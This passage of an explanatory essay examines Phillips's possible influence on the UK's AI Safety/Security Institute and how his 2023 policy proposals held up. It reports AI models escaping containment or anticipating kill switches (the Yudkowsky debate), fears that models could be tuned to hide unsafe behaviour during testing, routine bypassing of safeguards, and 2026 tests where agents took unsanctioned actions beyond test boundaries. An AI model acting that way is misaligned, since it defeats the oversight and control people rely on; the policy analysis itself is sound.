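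Phillips's link to Clifford may matter most, because Clifford had a part in the design. Ministers named Clifford chair of ARIA in July 2022, while Phillips was still in No 10. Phillips said in 2024 that Clifford and Ilan Gur, ARIA's chief executive, came to him "from time to time" for input on the agency. That is good evidence that Clifford valued Phillips's opinion about ARIA. It doesn't show that they discussed the Taskforce in the spring of 2023, though they probably did, given how similar their interests were.

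In the same interview, Phillips passed on advice for special advisers that he had heard from "someone very senior in the Sunak administration", which was to act as if you've already been fired. So he had probably stayed in touch with somebody senior in the government after he left, although he doesn't say when he heard the advice or whether they ever talked about AI.

These connections show that Phillips had the opportunity to influence the Taskforce, but they are weak evidence that he did, because so few people in Britain understood both AI and Whitehall that most of them knew each other. Phillips would probably have known Clifford and Vallance whether or not he ever advised them on AI. And if Clifford or de Zoete had told Phillips what No 10 was considering, his proposals would have resembled the government's plans without causing them.

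The lack of any mention of Phillips is also weak evidence against his influence. Journalists like scenes with famous people, and politicians rarely list the people who briefed them. Sunak thanked "an amazing team" without naming its members when he told Smith how the summit came together, and The New York Times traced the Institute to the Downing Street meeting without mentioning de Zoete or Clifford. These omissions don't show that de Zoete and Clifford did nothing. An outsider who had sent a few persuasive messages would be even easier to leave out.

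Dunn's omission of a large role for Phillips should count for more than some other omissions, because he spoke to Phillips directly and was writing about how AI took hold in Westminster. If Phillips had described a large role, Dunn would have had reason to report it. A small role, such as commenting on a draft or encouraging an official who already agreed with him, might never have come up.

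## What did Phillips think of the results?

Phillips gave his fullest known verdict in a Spectator article of 28 October 2023, four days before the Bletchley summit opened. He thought the government had "done a decent job of being ahead of the curve" just by hosting a summit, but he wanted ministers to go much further. He wrote the article before the Institute existed, so he couldn't judge how well it has worked, and he may have changed his mind in the three years since.

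### What he wanted in October 2023

Phillips worried mainly that AI companies were in a race that none felt able to leave. He wrote that they knew the risks, but each feared becoming irrelevant if it slowed down. He took their leaders' short timelines seriously because their predictions had usually been right. He also pointed out that governments did not agree that AI was a big risk, let alone that they should regulate it.

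Phillips complained that companies preferred to evaluate their own models, with partners they had picked, so outsiders had no oversight of what they were building. He also objected that companies ran evaluations only after they had built a model. He accepted that such tests had some benefits but thought they did nothing to slow the race. He wanted the government to push for a rule barring companies from releasing the next generation of AI without a proper audit of the risks, and to set up an independent body to appraise those risks.

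More broadly, Phillips thought regulation depended on companies' goodwill instead of binding rules, because American politics was paralysed and other countries lacked expertise. This risked regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. AI companies would in effect write and mark their own tests.

Phillips was more tentative about some of his other ideas. His "one suggestion" was an international laboratory, which would put several parties in charge of AI development instead of a single company. He wrote that the government "could" promote a cap on the computing power used to train models, to stop them improving exponentially. He was firmer about physical security, writing that the Taskforce should argue for measures such as "kill switches" so that people could stop a dangerous model from escaping and evolving on its own.

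He had defended two of these ideas that July in *Should we fear AI?* (2023), a Spectator conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, head of research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone if companies carried on as they were, and wanted to shut the work down. Phillips replied that this was politically unachievable, because China and the West would each have to be very sure that the other had no secret laboratory, and he thought this would be hard to verify in China. He preferred an AI version of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where both sides could see the work and fund algorithms that people can interpret. This would not fully solve the problem he had raised, since either side could still run a secret laboratory alongside the shared one.

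They also disagreed about kill switches. Yudkowsky thought that if a system were vastly smarter than people, it would anticipate any switch they could imagine. Phillips answered that it might infer that a switch existed, but could not infer where it was or who controlled it. He pointed out that power also depends on who trusts whom and who has the keys to which rooms, and that people could limit how much data a system could communicate. Yudkowsky replied that anyone careful enough to take all these precautions would not build the system.

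### Later statements

Phillips does not seem to have published a verdict on the Institute since 2023, although a newsletter or social media post would be easy to miss. In his Statecraft interview, given after the July 2024 election, he complained that neither main party had put bold commitments on science and technology in its manifesto. Labour had promised binding regulation of the companies building the most powerful models, so he was probably thinking of research policy, not AI safety. He also said he had stopped commenting on ARIA because he was asking everyone else to give it ten years before judging it. He may feel the same about the Institute, but he did not say so.

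Phillips's seminar at RoRI was about the government's role in making Britain a "science superpower". In the New Statesman in April 2026, Dunn wrote that the Institute was "still regarded as a global leader in the field". Phillips's quotes in the article are about his time in government.

The Institute's record can therefore show how well his 2023 criticisms have held up, but not whether he still holds them.

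### The request for model weights

The summer 2023 negotiations over access to models are a good test of Phillips's fear about goodwill. According to TIME, the three chief executives promised Sunak access when they met in May. The agreed wording did not specify whether the companies would hand over their model weights, put their models on government computers secure enough for classified tests, or only provide a link to a model on their own machines, where their staff could watch.

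When officials asked for the weights, the companies refused to hand over what they saw as their most valuable intellectual property. Agreeing could also have led other governments, including undemocratic ones, to make similar demands, and the companies had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft. Officials dropped the request once it was clear they could do the testing they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that they should never have asked.

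They still did not want the companies to watch the tests, because some researchers worried that a company might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that testers could ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, because a model that could give detailed advice on the harmless virus could also do so for the dangerous one.

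The episode partly supports Phillips. Officials decided that keeping the companies friendly was more important than pressing them, because the testers relied on access the companies could withdraw. Irving said this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime".

However, the companies did not write the government's tests, and they agreed not to watch the testing. They kept control of how closely outsiders could examine their models, which is a real weakness but a smaller one than Phillips had feared. It is also unclear whether a British law would have got the government the models' weights. Most of the leading companies are American and might have kept their models out of Britain instead.

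### The Institute's record

Phillips had complained since his time in No 10 that the government lacked technical experts, and the Institute's recruitment is probably the best answer to that complaint. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, as TIME reported in January 2025. By then its staff had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The total had passed 30 by 28 April 2026, according to the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026).

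Some of the tests revealed weaknesses. When British and American staff jointly tested a version of Claude, they found that users could "routinely" get around its safeguards. The Institute also released a free tool for testing AI systems, which has become popular with businesses and other governments.

By May 2026, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore had formed bodies similar to the Institute, according to the New York Times. In April, the Institute's tests had shown that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said afterwards that many countries wanted to learn from the Institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, called the Institute the "anchor" of Britain's leading role in international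 discussions about governing AI.

Some of the praise comes from people with a stake in the Institute. In early 2026 de Zoete, who had helped to create it, told The Spectator Australia that, thanks to the Institute, Britain had the best technical team of any Western government. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that he was one of its two directors by November. Praise from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research group, is more convincing because the group was criticising the system. It described the AI Security Institute's technical capacity as world-class, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

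It is harder to tell whether all this testing has made AI safer. The Institute often does not publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Irving also told TIME that the science of evaluations was not strong enough to rule out all risks, so his staff could identify dangers but not certify a model as safe. Parliament could require companies to pass Phillips's proposed audit before releasing a model, but in early 2025 nobody could have designed one that reliably showed a model was safe.

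His complaint that evaluations come too late has held up better. Even when the Institute tests a model before release, the company has usually finished training it and may already be using it internally. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* acknowledged that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

Recent tests also support his concern about containment. In July 2026, the Institute's staff recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Some agents crossed the boundaries of the tests and reached real systems, though the Institute found no real-world harm. The risks came partly from the agents' access to the internet, tools and credentials. Phillips was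 right when he told Yudkowsky that people could restrict this sort of access, but he may have been too optimistic about how often they would, because companies can sell agents largely because of that access.

### No power to compel access

As of November 2026, the Institute had no legal power to make a company hand over a model for testing. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) lists this among ten gaps in British AI safety policy. The committee praised the Institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give the Institute access to models before release, disclose incidents, or act when its assessment of a model differs from their own.

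Several of the other gaps resemble those Phillips complained about in 2023. The committee found that Britain lacked independent verification of companies' safety claims, a requirement for safety evidence before release, sufficient controls on training and containment, and government powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. Its list does not include an international laboratory or a cap on computing power, the two ideas Phillips had proposed most tentatively.

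Ministers have promised to change the law before. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, the Labour government said while the Institute still had its original name that it would put it on a statutory footing and soon consult on binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. Even that might not have let the Institute compel access, because the stated aim was to strengthen its voluntary work with companies. In the summer of 2026 Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out legislation. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported in October that the government was planning "tweaks to legislation", but a month later the committee found that there was still no legal framework for frontier AI safety.

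The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a separate regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm. The AI Safety Institute has not asked for such powers. In its October paper, it says it is not trying to "mandate requirements" and offers to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal standards. Phillips might see a risk of capture, since companies would help write the standards for their own conduct. But the AI Safety Institute's researchers can at least challenge what the companies propose, which few officials could have done in 2023.

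Access also depends on the American government, a problem Phillips did not discuss in his article. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until American officials had reviewed them, on the grounds that the companies are American. A British law might do little to help if Washington told the companies not to comply.

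The Institute can influence policy without such a law. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and cited a letter in which the Institute's directors wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, and his principles for it include independent verification of how companies develop AI.
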